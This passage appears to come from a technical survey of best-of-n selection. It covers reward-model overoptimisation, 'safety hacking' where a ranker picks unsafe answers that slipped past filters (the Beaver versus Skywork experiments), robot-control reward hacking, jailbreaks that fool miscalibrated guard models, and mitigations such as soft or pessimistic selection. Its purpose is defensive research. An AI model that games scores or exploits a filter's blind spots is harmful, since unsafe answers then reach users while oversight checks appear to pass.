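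The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the base model's level at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the divergence, all the improvement is lost at four times the divergence of the peak. If quality peaks at n = 16, for instance, it returns to the starting level at roughly n = 4,200. Drawing somewhat too many answers therefore lowers average quality only slightly, but it can make rare harms much more common. In the earlier example, going from 16 draws to 100 raised the share of dangerous answers from 15% to 63%. Average quality may barely change in such a case if the gold model does not penalise those answers heavily.

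Larger proxies and more training data led to higher peaks and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection but overoptimised about as much. The main limitation is that the gold model predicts human preferences, so it probably misses some of the same flaws as proxies trained on its judgments. When both models score a flawed answer highly, this design counts the flaw as an improvement.

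Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 user requests and made up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

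√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the builder allows. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

Under this formula, preference data can support only a limited amount of selection. Once K exceeds roughly log M, a larger n gives no further gain and adds a risk of overoptimisation. Collecting more data raises the limit slowly, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about a quarter. The rule concerns average quality when the comparisons cover ordinary answers. If hardly any comparisons involve a dangerous answer, adding more of the same kind may do little for safety.

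### Tuning n and softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing n before quality falls. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds that point using a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a trusted score, for example from an expensive judge. It converts each proxy score to its rank u in the sample, scaled from 0 to 1, and computes the winner's average trusted score for any n by weighting each answer by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The best n is where this average stops rising. The builder can use the same sample for every n instead of running the system at each setting.

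For safety, the trusted score can simply be a label, safe or unsafe, but it is hard to get enough labels on the high-scoring answers that are likely to be selected. At n = 256, half of all winners come from the top 0.27% of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains about three of those. A builder who plans to use large n should therefore draw many more answers, score them all automatically and have people label mainly the highest-scoring ones. The best n may also differ from request to request, and a single setting for the whole system can be too high for the requests where errors do most harm.

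Another remedy keeps n fixed but makes the choice less strict. Soft best-of-n picks answer i with probability

exp(λrᵢ) / (exp(λr₁) + … + exp(λrₙ))

where rᵢ is its score. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Take the four invented answers to the warfarin question, where the dangerous answer D scored 4.1 and the safe ones 3.7, 3.2 and 2.9. Best-of-n always returns D. Soft selection returns it 87% of the time at λ = 5 and 42% at λ = 1, while a random choice would return it 25% of the time. Softening the choice thus brings the rate of dangerous answers down towards the base model's own rate, but no lower when those answers have the highest scores. It also gives up some of the benefit of selection on requests where the score is right.

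Khalaf and colleagues tested these remedies with a base model of 1.4 billion parameters and proxies of 44 million. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each proxy ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests. Where the true score rose and then fell, choosing the right n or λ kept it at its peak. Where the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy's score. The experiment measured general quality, not safety, and finding the right setting required the gold score or a search over settings.

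### The role of coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how far best-of-n falls short of an ideal system. They define coverage as how likely the ideal system's answers are to come from the base model. If the ideal system gives only good answers, and 5% of the base model's answers are good, then the coverage coefficient C is 1/0.05, or 20. A higher C means that good answers are rarer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

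C/n + ε√n

where ε is the typical size of the score's errors on the base model's answers.

The first part is the risk of drawing no good answer, and the second is the risk of picking an answer whose score is wrong. Multiplying n by four divides the first by four and doubles the second. The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so a more accurate score makes a larger n worthwhile. If the base model rarely gives safe and useful advice on some subject, the system needs many draws to find it, but more draws also make it more likely to pick a wrongly scored answer. Improving the base model on that subject avoids this conflict.

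Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n does worse than the best possible method at every n. They propose an alternative, inference-time pessimism, which draws n answers and uses their scores to set a cut-off. It then goes through the answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, and returns the first one it accepts. A setting β controls how low the cut-off is. For any fixed β, the method can make an answer more likely only up to a limit, and unlike the limit for best-of-n, this one doesn't rise with the number of draws. Performance therefore never drops below a guaranteed level.

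The researchers compared best-of-n with pessimism on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and a set of mathematics and chemistry questions, using four reward models and up to 8,192 draws per question. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered the accuracy of the base model, Phi-3-Mini, by 5.6%, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of question set and reward model, but many of the differences could have been due to chance. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for it but a fixed, very large number of draws for best-of-n. They suspect that the gap was small because the answers to these questions are simply right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned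 best-of-n does nearly as well as possible in such cases.

### Penalising unusual answers

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use this to lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. On an unusual answer the network makes larger errors, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the score:

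adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

The selector then returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. The penalty costs about as much computation as scoring the answer once more.

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers (n) per question from a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the small network only on school mathematics (GSM8K) but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and general reasoning (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

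| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the losses at n = 512 on every test. On the two less familiar tests, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that using its scores made the selection worse. A builder who moves a selector to a new subject should therefore check whether choosing by score still beats choosing at random.

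In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The wrong solution ignored the required format for the final answer, so part of the improvement may come from detecting badly formatted answers.

Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety but did not test whether it does. The outcome would depend on whether unsafe answers are unusual. A bizarre reply that encourages violence is probably unusual. But ordinary text very often says that ibuprofen is fine for a headache, so an answer that repeats this to someone on warfarin may look typical. The penalty could even lower the score of a careful answer that includes an uncommon warning.

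### Best-of-n when the aim is to win comparisons

The finding that best-of-n can be worse than other methods depends on how one measures success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reply that average true reward is often the wrong measure. Reward models learn only from choices between two answers, so the size of a reward has no clear meaning. Sriraman and Block (Block also co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues) instead use the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. They likewise measure the score's error by how often the score ranks a pair of answers wrongly.

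With this measure, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that only draws and scores answers, apart from a logarithmic factor. Pessimism can do much worse. But a large n is still dangerous in their analysis, because the part of the shortfall that comes from errors in the score grows in proportion to n.

The proof that best-of-n is inferior relied on rare answers whose true reward differs greatly from their score. Best-of-n does better when judged by win rate because such answers hardly affect it. Each comparison counts as one win or one loss, however bad the losing answer is. If 1% of a system's answers are dangerous, they can lower its win rate by at most one percentage point. Yet an owner who considers a dangerous answer a hundred times as bad as an ordinary poor one would consider that 1% as bad as a poor answer to every request. Sriraman and Block also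 show that a score with few ranking errors does not guarantee a good average reward. Their win-rate result is a reason to keep best-of-n for ordinary quality, but it gives no assurance about rare, severe harm.

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple rule that stops the decline at large n. The system draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M. With N = 256 and M = 16, it picks randomly from the 16 highest-scoring answers. No answer becomes more than M times as likely as before, however many the system draws. If 1% of answers have a dangerous trait and those answers always score highest, the trait would reach about 16% of users under this rule, compared with 92% under ordinary best-of-256. Best-of-16 gives about the same rate with one-sixteenth as many answers, but under the new rule, raising N further does not worsen the results. A builder still has to choose M, and they expect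 most systems to keep using best-of-n. Their results are mathematical, and they ran no experiments.

### Safety and task scores in robot control

The studies above mostly report a single measure of quality, but Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured safety and task success separately in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. The candidates are short sequences of robot movements, which a vision-language-action model produces from camera images and a written instruction. A simulator predicts what each sequence would do over five control steps, deducts points for predicted safety violations such as touching a person's hand, and adds points for progress on the task. Safety and progress have equal weight. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeats.

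The researchers ran 60 simulated tasks ten times each, with 1 to 75 candidates per decision. They compared an accurate simulator with three faulty ones. One had objects in the wrong positions, typically off by 10 cm in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. Safe completion means the robot finished the task without any violation.

| Scorer and selection rule | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
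|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate simulator, best of 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position errors, best of 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Position errors, soft selection | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak, best of 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too weak, soft selection | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong, best of 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Arm too strong, soft selection | 52.2% | 7.2% |

With an accurate simulator, selection more than halved the robot's safety violations. With the faulty simulators, it lowered them only from 10.3% to 9.1% on average, about a fifth of the reduction achieved with the accurate one.

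In some groups of tasks, though, larger n did reduce safety. On the hardest tasks near people, when the simulated arm was too strong, increasing n from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. In a banana-placing task, when the arm was too weak, violations rose from 40% at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50, but the robot finished every time, so checking only task completion would have missed the problem. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, and the banana figures rest on ten runs each. A larger set of runs confirmed the pattern for the tasks near people, with violations rising from 13% to 20%.

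The researchers distinguish two ways of choosing an unsafe movement. In the first, the simulator predicts the violation, but progress on the task outweighs the deduction. A larger safety weight can prevent this. In the second, the simulator predicts no violation, so discarding every movement it predicts to be unsafe would not help. These missed violations became more common as n grew. In a subset of 40 tasks, the number of decisions with a missed violation rose from 17 to 50 when the arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. A robot also makes up to 40 such decisions in one run. If each decision carried an independent 1% risk of a violation, about a third of 40-decision runs would include one.

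Soft selection helped modestly, raising safe completion by 1 to 4 percentage points and lowering violations by about 2. The table shows the most favourable of four settings for each fault, which the researchers could identify only by trying all four. No setting was best on both measures under every fault. With 600 runs per setting, some of the improvement may also be due to chance.

They then tuned the weights on the safety and task scores to maximise the combined reward that an accurate simulator would give. This cut violations from 5.4% to 4.4% when the arm was too strong but raised them from 3.2% to 5.1% when it was too weak. With position errors, the tuning set the safety weight to zero, presumably because the predicted violations were too unreliable to improve the combined reward. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7% and violations from 8.5% to 9.2%. A builder who tunes a selector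 on a combined score should therefore set a separate limit on violations, or the tuning may remove the safety term.

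## Putting a safety filter before the ranker

A common way to stop unsafe answers from winning is to remove them before the ranker chooses, as LaMDA and some of the Alexa Prize socialbots did. Wachi and colleagues call this design constrained best-of-n and analyse how it fails. For a request x, the system draws n answers and follows the rule

ŷ = argmax r(x, yᵢ), over all i with g(x, yᵢ) ≥ b

where r is the score, g is the filter's estimate that the answer is safe, and b is the threshold. The answers that pass are the survivors. If there are none, the system abstains.

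Safety hacking occurs when the system returns an answer that passes the filter but violates the true safety criterion. It can happen through ordinary sampling, without an attacker. The filter lets some unsafe answers through, and the ranker may then choose them more often than their share of the remaining answers would suggest.

### How much gets past the filter

Contamination, the share of survivors that are unsafe, depends on the request as well as the filter. Suppose a filter catches 95% of unsafe answers and passes 95% of safe ones. If 1% of the model's answers to an ordinary request are unsafe, only about one survivor in 1,900 is unsafe. If 95% of its answers to a hostile request are unsafe, half of the survivors are unsafe. A filter's accuracy on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to contamination on the requests where the filter matters most.

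Wachi and colleagues prove that contamination is at most

e² / (b²q)

where e is the filter's typical error (the root mean square over the model's answers) and q is the share of answers that pass. The limit gets weaker as q falls, because the same number of mistakes makes up a larger part of a small set of survivors.

A system that picked at random among the answers that passed the filter would return unsafe answers at the same rate as they occur among those answers. This rate is a baseline for measuring the ranker's effect.

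### When unsafe survivors win

The ranker returns only the top survivor, so the outcome depends on the upper tails of the scores, meaning how often safe and unsafe survivors reach very high scores. To turn this into numbers, choose any cutoff score t. Let s be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let u be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The rate of safety hacking is then at least

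(1 − s)ⁿ − (1 − s − u)ⁿ

and at most

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ + (1 − s − u)ⁿ

The lower bound on the hacking rate is the probability that at least one unsafe survivor scores above t and no safe one does, since an unsafe answer must then win. The upper bound is one minus the probability that at least one safe survivor scores above t and no unsafe one does, since a safe answer must then win. Both bounds hold for every t, so a builder can try different cutoffs to find the tightest ones.

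A simpler version uses the expected number of survivors above the cutoff, which is n·s for safe answers and n·u for unsafe ones. With an expected 0.1 safe survivors and 3 unsafe ones, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 86% of the time. With 3 safe and 0.1 unsafe, it does so at most 15% of the time. Estimating these expected numbers requires reliable safety labels on high-scoring answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) presents a related check of score tails for best-of-n as an audit before deployment, and that check also requires independent verification against the truth.

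### A worked example with three classes of answer

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simulation. Of the answers drawn, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Among the answers that pass, the safe ones have a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The ranker's score is this quality plus a normally distributed random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones, so the score is much less reliable for unsafe answers.

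With one draw, the hacking rate is 0.023, close to the contamination of 1/40. With 8,192 draws, it rises to 0.9996, and the average true quality of the returned answer falls from 0.786 to 0.200. The table shows why. Its figures are approximate and derived from the set-up, and its last row agrees with the simulation.

| Draws | Safe survivors | Unsafe survivors | Best safe score | Chance that one unsafe survivor beats it | Hacking rate |
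|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 20% | 3% |
| 512 | 200 | 5 | 1.35 | 13% | 47% |
| 8,192 | 3,200 | 82 | 1.5 | 10% | 99.96% |

Safe survivors outnumber unsafe ones by 39 to 1 in every row. But the safe scores lie close together, so drawing 500 times as many raises the best one only from about 1.1 to 1.5. Each unsafe survivor has roughly a one in ten chance of beating the best safe score, and at 8,192 draws there are 82 unsafe survivors. The lower bound with a cutoff of 1.75 confirms, without simulation, that the hacking rate is at least 99%.

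The researchers checked this explanation by changing the set-up. When they gave unsafe survivors the same small scoring error as safe ones, the hacking rate fell to zero by 32 draws. When they set the error for unsafe survivors to 0.6, the rate at 8,192 draws was 70%. When they removed the unsafe survivors, the rate was zero at every n. A large n is therefore harmful only if some unsafe answers survive the filter and score very highly.

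*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses the same contest between right and wrong answers. If both kinds of score follow normal distributions and wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w those of wrong answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If the means differ by only 0.5, it is about 7. Such sensitivity makes the formula risky as a way to set n. It also leaves out how common each kind of answer is. For the three-class example it gives a value just above 1, although the table shows that unsafe answers win about half the time only at around 500 draws, because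 they are so much rarer. The formula is more useful as a warning that a score can work well at small n and still fail later.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Builders usually judge a filter or a reward model by its average error over many answers. Wachi and colleagues show that safety hacking can become almost certain even when the average errors of both are arbitrarily small.

Their example has only two possible answers. Suppose the model gives the unsafe one once in 1,000 draws. The filter rates it exactly at the threshold, say 0.8, and the ranker scores it 0.01 higher than the safe answer. Both components score the safe answer correctly. The filter's typical error is then about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranker's is about 0.0003. Yet the unsafe answer wins whenever the model generates it, so with 3,000 draws the system returns it 95% of the time. Making the unsafe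 answer ten times rarer lowers both errors, but a system that draws ten times as many answers still returns it 95% of the time.

The same holds when scoring errors have normal tails, as in the three-class example. If those tails are heavier for unsafe answers that pass the filter, the hacking rate approaches 100% as n grows. However large the safe answers' advantage in true quality, it only delays this, because it stays fixed while the largest scoring errors keep growing.

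These results show only what can happen, and only when n is large. Whether the effect matters at the settings builders use depends on how real reward models score the unsafe answers that real filters miss.

### The Beaver and Skywork comparison

Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B generated the answers, Llama Guard 3 filtered them with a threshold of 0.95, and two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, each ranked the same answers that passed. A classifier made for HarmBench, one of the collections that supplied the requests, determined which of these answers were unsafe. The table splits each reward model's hacking rate by cause, as shares of the requests for which at least one answer passed the filter. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

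| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate with 1 draw | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Hacking rate with 256 draws | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| – no safe answer survived | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| – an unsafe survivor outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

With a single draw, the ranker has only one answer to choose from, so the whole 9.1% consists of requests where the only answer that passed the filter was unsafe. With 256 draws, nearly every request had at least one safe answer that passed, and the share with only unsafe ones fell to 1.6%. Ranking with Skywork kept part of this benefit, but ranking with Beaver more than cancelled it by choosing an unsafe answer in 11.7% of cases where a safe one was available.

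As n grew, Beaver scored the winning answers higher, but GPT-5 mini, which judged whether answers were both safe and useful, scored them lower.

The way the two reward models were trained probably explains much of the difference. Beaver's comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The reward model learned only from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned about harm. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The more complete answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues meant the two models to work together, but the experiment used the reward model with a different safety component, so it shows what happens when answers are ranked on helpfulness alone.

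Skywork's reward model was trained on much broader data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 26 million preference pairs, which language models and human annotators selected and corrected. The version in the experiment scored 96.7 out of 100 on the safety part of RewardBench v2, a test in which the reward model picks the best of several answers. On another best-of-n test it scored 82.8% for harmlessness. These scores fit its better result here, but among the answers that passed the filter, it still ranked an unsafe one above every safe one in 5.3% of cases.

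Safety benchmarks are a useful first screen for a reward model, but a builder should also check how the model ranks the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that when a proxy score used in training was inaccurate for the best answers, results looked acceptable under light optimisation but collapsed as optimisation increased.

Wachi and colleagues repeated the Beaver test with another filter, ShieldGemma, and set its threshold so that it passed about the same share of answers as Llama Guard (82% against 83%). The hacking rate with one draw was 12.1%, so two filters that are equally strict on average can let through different amounts of unsafe text. With 256 draws the rate rose by 2.7 percentage points to 14.8%, compared with a rise of 4.3 points with Llama Guard. As before, cases where no safe answer passed the filter fell, from 12.1% to 1.0%, and cases where an unsafe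 answer passed and outscored the safe ones rose, from zero to 13.8%.

All the answers came from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024, and the main filter and the reward models were about the same size. Current systems are far more capable, so their rates could be quite different. Every request was harmful, so 13.4% does not estimate the rate for ordinary traffic. The HarmBench classifier supplied the labels treated as ground truth, and the ranking could favour answers that it mislabels. The comparison between the two reward models is more reliable than the individual rates, because both ranked the same answers and were scored against the same labels.

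Both the theory and the experiment assume that the system draws its answers independently, filters them once and ranks them once. Many current systems revise an answer after scoring it, or search step by step for a better one. Wachi and colleagues suspect that these methods could amplify a filter's mistakes more, because the system repeatedly pushes answers towards high scores, but they did not test this.

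### Limiting how much the ranker can favour an answer

Since amplification comes from always taking the top survivor, one remedy is to make the choice less strict. Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which applies the pessimism of Huang and colleagues to the answers that pass the filter. It works as follows:

1. Draw n answers and discard those that fail the filter.
2. Limit the scores to a fixed range of width W, so that one extreme score cannot dominate.
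3. Give each survivor the weight max(0, (rᵢ − λ)/β), with λ chosen so that the weights average 1.
4. Return a survivor at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The choice is almost random when β is large and almost always the top-scoring answer when β is small. In the warfarin example with a threshold of 0.80, constrained best-of-n always returns the dangerous answer D. The new method returns it 41% of the time at β = 1 and 75% at β = 0.2, compared with 25% for a random pick.

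No answer that passes the filter can become more than 1 + W/β times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick, however many answers the system draws. In the three-class simulation, W was 4 and β was 1, so the limit was 5. With contamination of 2.5%, safety hacking could not exceed 12.5%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% as the number of draws ranged from one to 8,192. With β = 0.02, which is close to taking the top score, the rate reached 15%.

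Wachi and colleagues also prove a general limit for any way of choosing among survivors. The hacking rate differs from the contamination κ by at most

√( (C − 1) κ (1 − κ) )

where C measures how strongly the method concentrates on particular answers. It is 1 for a random pick, and at most 1 + W/β for constrained pessimistic sampling.

Neither limit reduces the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter. If that share is half, as in the hostile request above, even a random pick is unsafe half the time. The method can still give unsafe answers more weight than safe ones, because it has no information about which answers the filter wrongly passed.

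Constrained pessimistic sampling can also discard useful information in the ranking. With Skywork and 256 draws, its hacking rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for plain selection and 9.1% for a single draw. Skywork's highest scores went to safe answers more often than to unsafe ones, so always taking the top answer worked better than constrained pessimistic sampling, which sometimes chose lower-ranked answers. With Beaver, where the top scores were misleading, constrained pessimistic sampling did better than plain selection.

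The choice between plain selection and the limit therefore depends on whether safe or unsafe answers score highest among those that pass the filter. A builder who has labelled enough of the high-scoring answers that pass and found them mostly safe can keep plain selection up to the n they tested. Beyond that n, unsafe answers could score highest. A builder without such labels has more reason to accept the limit and lose some quality.

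### A stricter threshold

Raising the threshold reduces contamination, but it may not reduce safety hacking by the same proportion. If a stricter filter let through a tenth as many unsafe answers in the three-class example and still passed all the safe ones, the hacking rate with 8,192 draws would still be about 54%. A better filter helps most when n is small enough that, for many requests, no unsafe answer gets through.

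The threshold setting is also hard to interpret. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine safety filters built on language models and found that they tend to be overconfident, and badly calibrated under jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. So a 0.95 estimated probability that an answer is safe doesn't mean that 95% of such answers are safe. Most estimates also lie near 0 or 1. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) tested an older version of Llama Guard and found that 80% to 93% of answers to jailbreak prompts had an estimated risk below 0.1 or above 0.9. Moving the threshold within the middle of the scale would change few verdicts and wouldn't catch the filter's confident mistakes.

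A strict filter wrongly rejects more in some subjects than in others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters trained to stop jailbreaks wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of protection. A system that draws many answers refuses only if the filter rejects all of them. If rejections were independent, a filter that rejects 26% of good answers would reject four in a row only 0.5% of the time. But a filter that reacts to the subject will often reject all of them together. Even when an answer passes, it may be the vaguest one, like the advice to "ask a doctor" in the warfarin example.

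Ball and Haupt warn that training a model to trigger the filter less often, to reduce refusals, tends to push answers towards the threshold, where the filter blocks more safe answers and passes more unsafe ones. They instead reward the model both for usefulness and for answers that the filter rates as clearly safe or clearly unsafe. With Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the harmfulness of the filtered output, as scored by GPT-4.1, from 0.19 to 0.04. The tests did not include a ranker, so they don't show whether one would score the remaining unsafe answers highly.

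### Abstaining when nothing passes

A system should refuse when no answer passes the filter, since returning the least bad rejected answer would defeat the filter's purpose. But this safeguard weakens as the number of sampled answers grows. In the ShieldGemma test, the system refused 14.2% of requests when it sampled one answer and only 1.3% when it sampled 256.

For most of those requests, the extra draws probably produced at least one safe answer that passed the filter. On the worst requests, though, more draws mainly make it more likely that an unsafe answer passes. If every answer the model gives is unsafe and the filter catches each one independently with 99% probability, a single draw passes 1% of the time. With 256 draws, at least one passes 92% of the time, and the system then returns an unsafe answer.

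A stronger rule is to refuse when too few answers pass the filter. In this example, about 2.6 of the 256 answers would pass on average, so a system that requires at least 10% to pass would almost always refuse. This rule uses the rejected answers as evidence about the request, while ordinary constrained best-of-n ignores them. It would also refuse some legitimate questions on subjects where the filter wrongly rejects many safe answers, so a builder would need to test it on those subjects.

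The hacking rates above leave out requests on which the system abstained. Counted over all requests, the ShieldGemma rate rises more, from about 10.4% to 14.6% rather than from 12.1% to 14.8%. A builder should report unsafe answers and abstentions as shares of all requests, so that a change in one doesn't distort the other.

### Putting safety into the score

A filter treats all survivors alike. In the warfarin example, the ranker ignores the fact that the filter rated A at 0.96 and D at only 0.84. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, keep this kind of information by subtracting a penalty from the score:

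adjusted score = r − λc

Here r is a reward model's score for helpfulness, c is a cost model's score for harm, and λ is the weight given to harm. If the cost in the warfarin example is one minus the estimated safety, A scores higher than D once λ exceeds 3.3. Above 40, B scores highest, though it only says to ask a doctor. So a penalty can be too weak to help, or so strong that the selected answer is no longer useful.

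To set λ, the builder first decides what average cost is acceptable. Chittepu and colleagues then use 2,000 sample requests with 20 answers each. For any λ, they estimate the average cost if the system favoured answers with high adjusted scores. This cost never increases as λ rises, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that meets the target. They repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the requests and use a value near the top of the results, in case real requests differ from the sample. This takes about two minutes.

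The table shows the results for best-of-20 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Lower costs mean less harm according to the cost model.

| Highest average cost allowed | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

The method met every achievable target. The last steps required much larger increases in λ, which rose tenfold between −4.25 and −4.50. No value of λ could reach −5.00 because the base model's answers were not safe enough.

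It is less clear whether the answers became safer. According to separate reward and cost models from the Beaver project, best-of-20 without a penalty gave highly harmful answers, and the calibrated penalty gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. GPT-4o mini's ratings of answers to the same 1,024 requests differed little between no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That is plausible, but the main evidence then comes from models closely related to the method's own training data.

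The target also applies to the average, so a system can meet it with many very harmless answers and a few dangerous ones. An answer that scores high enough for helpfulness can win despite a large penalty. A filter prevents this by removing every answer it recognises as unsafe. The filter and the penalty therefore work better together, with the filter removing clear violations and the penalty helping to rank the remaining answers. If both use the same safety model, neither will catch an unsafe answer that the model confidently rates as safe.

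### Checking the winner with a second filter

A different safety model can catch some of those mistakes. Checking only the winner takes one extra call per request, so a builder can use a larger and slower model than would be practical for filtering all n answers. If a second filter caught 80% of the unsafe winners in the Beaver experiment, the hacking rate would fall from 13.4% to about 2.7%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because these answers have already passed one filter and a similar one may miss them for the same reasons.

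Some existing systems use two filters differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade in which a second classifier, which needs more computation than the first, examines only the content that the first has flagged. This saves computation, but the second classifier never examines an unsafe answer that the first one misses. Such a cascade prevents safety hacking only if the first classifier has a low threshold for flagging. A check on the winning answer has to run even when the first filter flagged nothing.

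The builder also has to decide what happens when the ranker's winner fails the second filter. If the system moves on to the next-best answer until one passes, it returns the same answer as if both filters had screened every candidate at the start. The ranker can then amplify the mistakes that the two filters share. If the system refuses instead, an unsafe answer gets only one chance to pass the second filter, but users receive more refusals. In the Beaver experiment, a safe answer was among the survivors in nearly nine out of ten cases of safety hacking, so in many of those cases the system would refuse even though it had a safe answer.

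## Using a language model to judge or merge the answers

A builder can also use a general language model as a judge, which chooses among the answers, or as an aggregator, which writes a new answer from them. Either role needs only a prompt, which can include safety requirements. But judges favour some answers for reasons other than quality, and one bad answer can mislead an aggregator.

### How a judge picks a winner

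The table compares four procedures for a pool of eight answers.

| Procedure | Calls to the judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each answer alone | 8 | Grades lie close together |
| Compare every pair | 28, or 56 with both orders | Cost |
| Knockout tournament | 7, or 14 with both orders | One wrong verdict removes a good answer |
| Rank all eight in one list | 1 | The order of the list can affect the ranking |

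When a judge grades answers one at a time, their order cannot influence it, but the grades may barely separate good answers from poor ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work, and then judge the answers. The model with the worst average rank still earned about 66% of the available points. A builder who uses grades needs a rule for ties, such as returning the answer that the safety filter rated highest.

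Comparing answers in pairs forces the judge to choose. A knockout tournament needs few comparisons, but the best answer has to win every round. If the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, the best of eight answers wins all three rounds only 51% of the time.

A small bias also grows with each round. Suppose one answer in a pool of 2ᵏ is unsafe, and the judge prefers it to any safe answer with probability p. It wins all k rounds with probability pᵏ, while a random pick would return it with probability 1/2ᵏ. The amplification is therefore

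(2p)ᵏ

With p = 0.6, the unsafe answer wins 1.7 times as often as it would under a random pick when there are eight answers, and 4.3 times as often when there are 256.

Ranking the whole list takes one call. Ansari and colleagues used this method, and on 100 of the questions they also tried it without the grading criteria in the prompt. The judges chose the same top answer with and without the criteria 87.1% of the time, so removing the criteria would have changed what the user read for about one request in eight.

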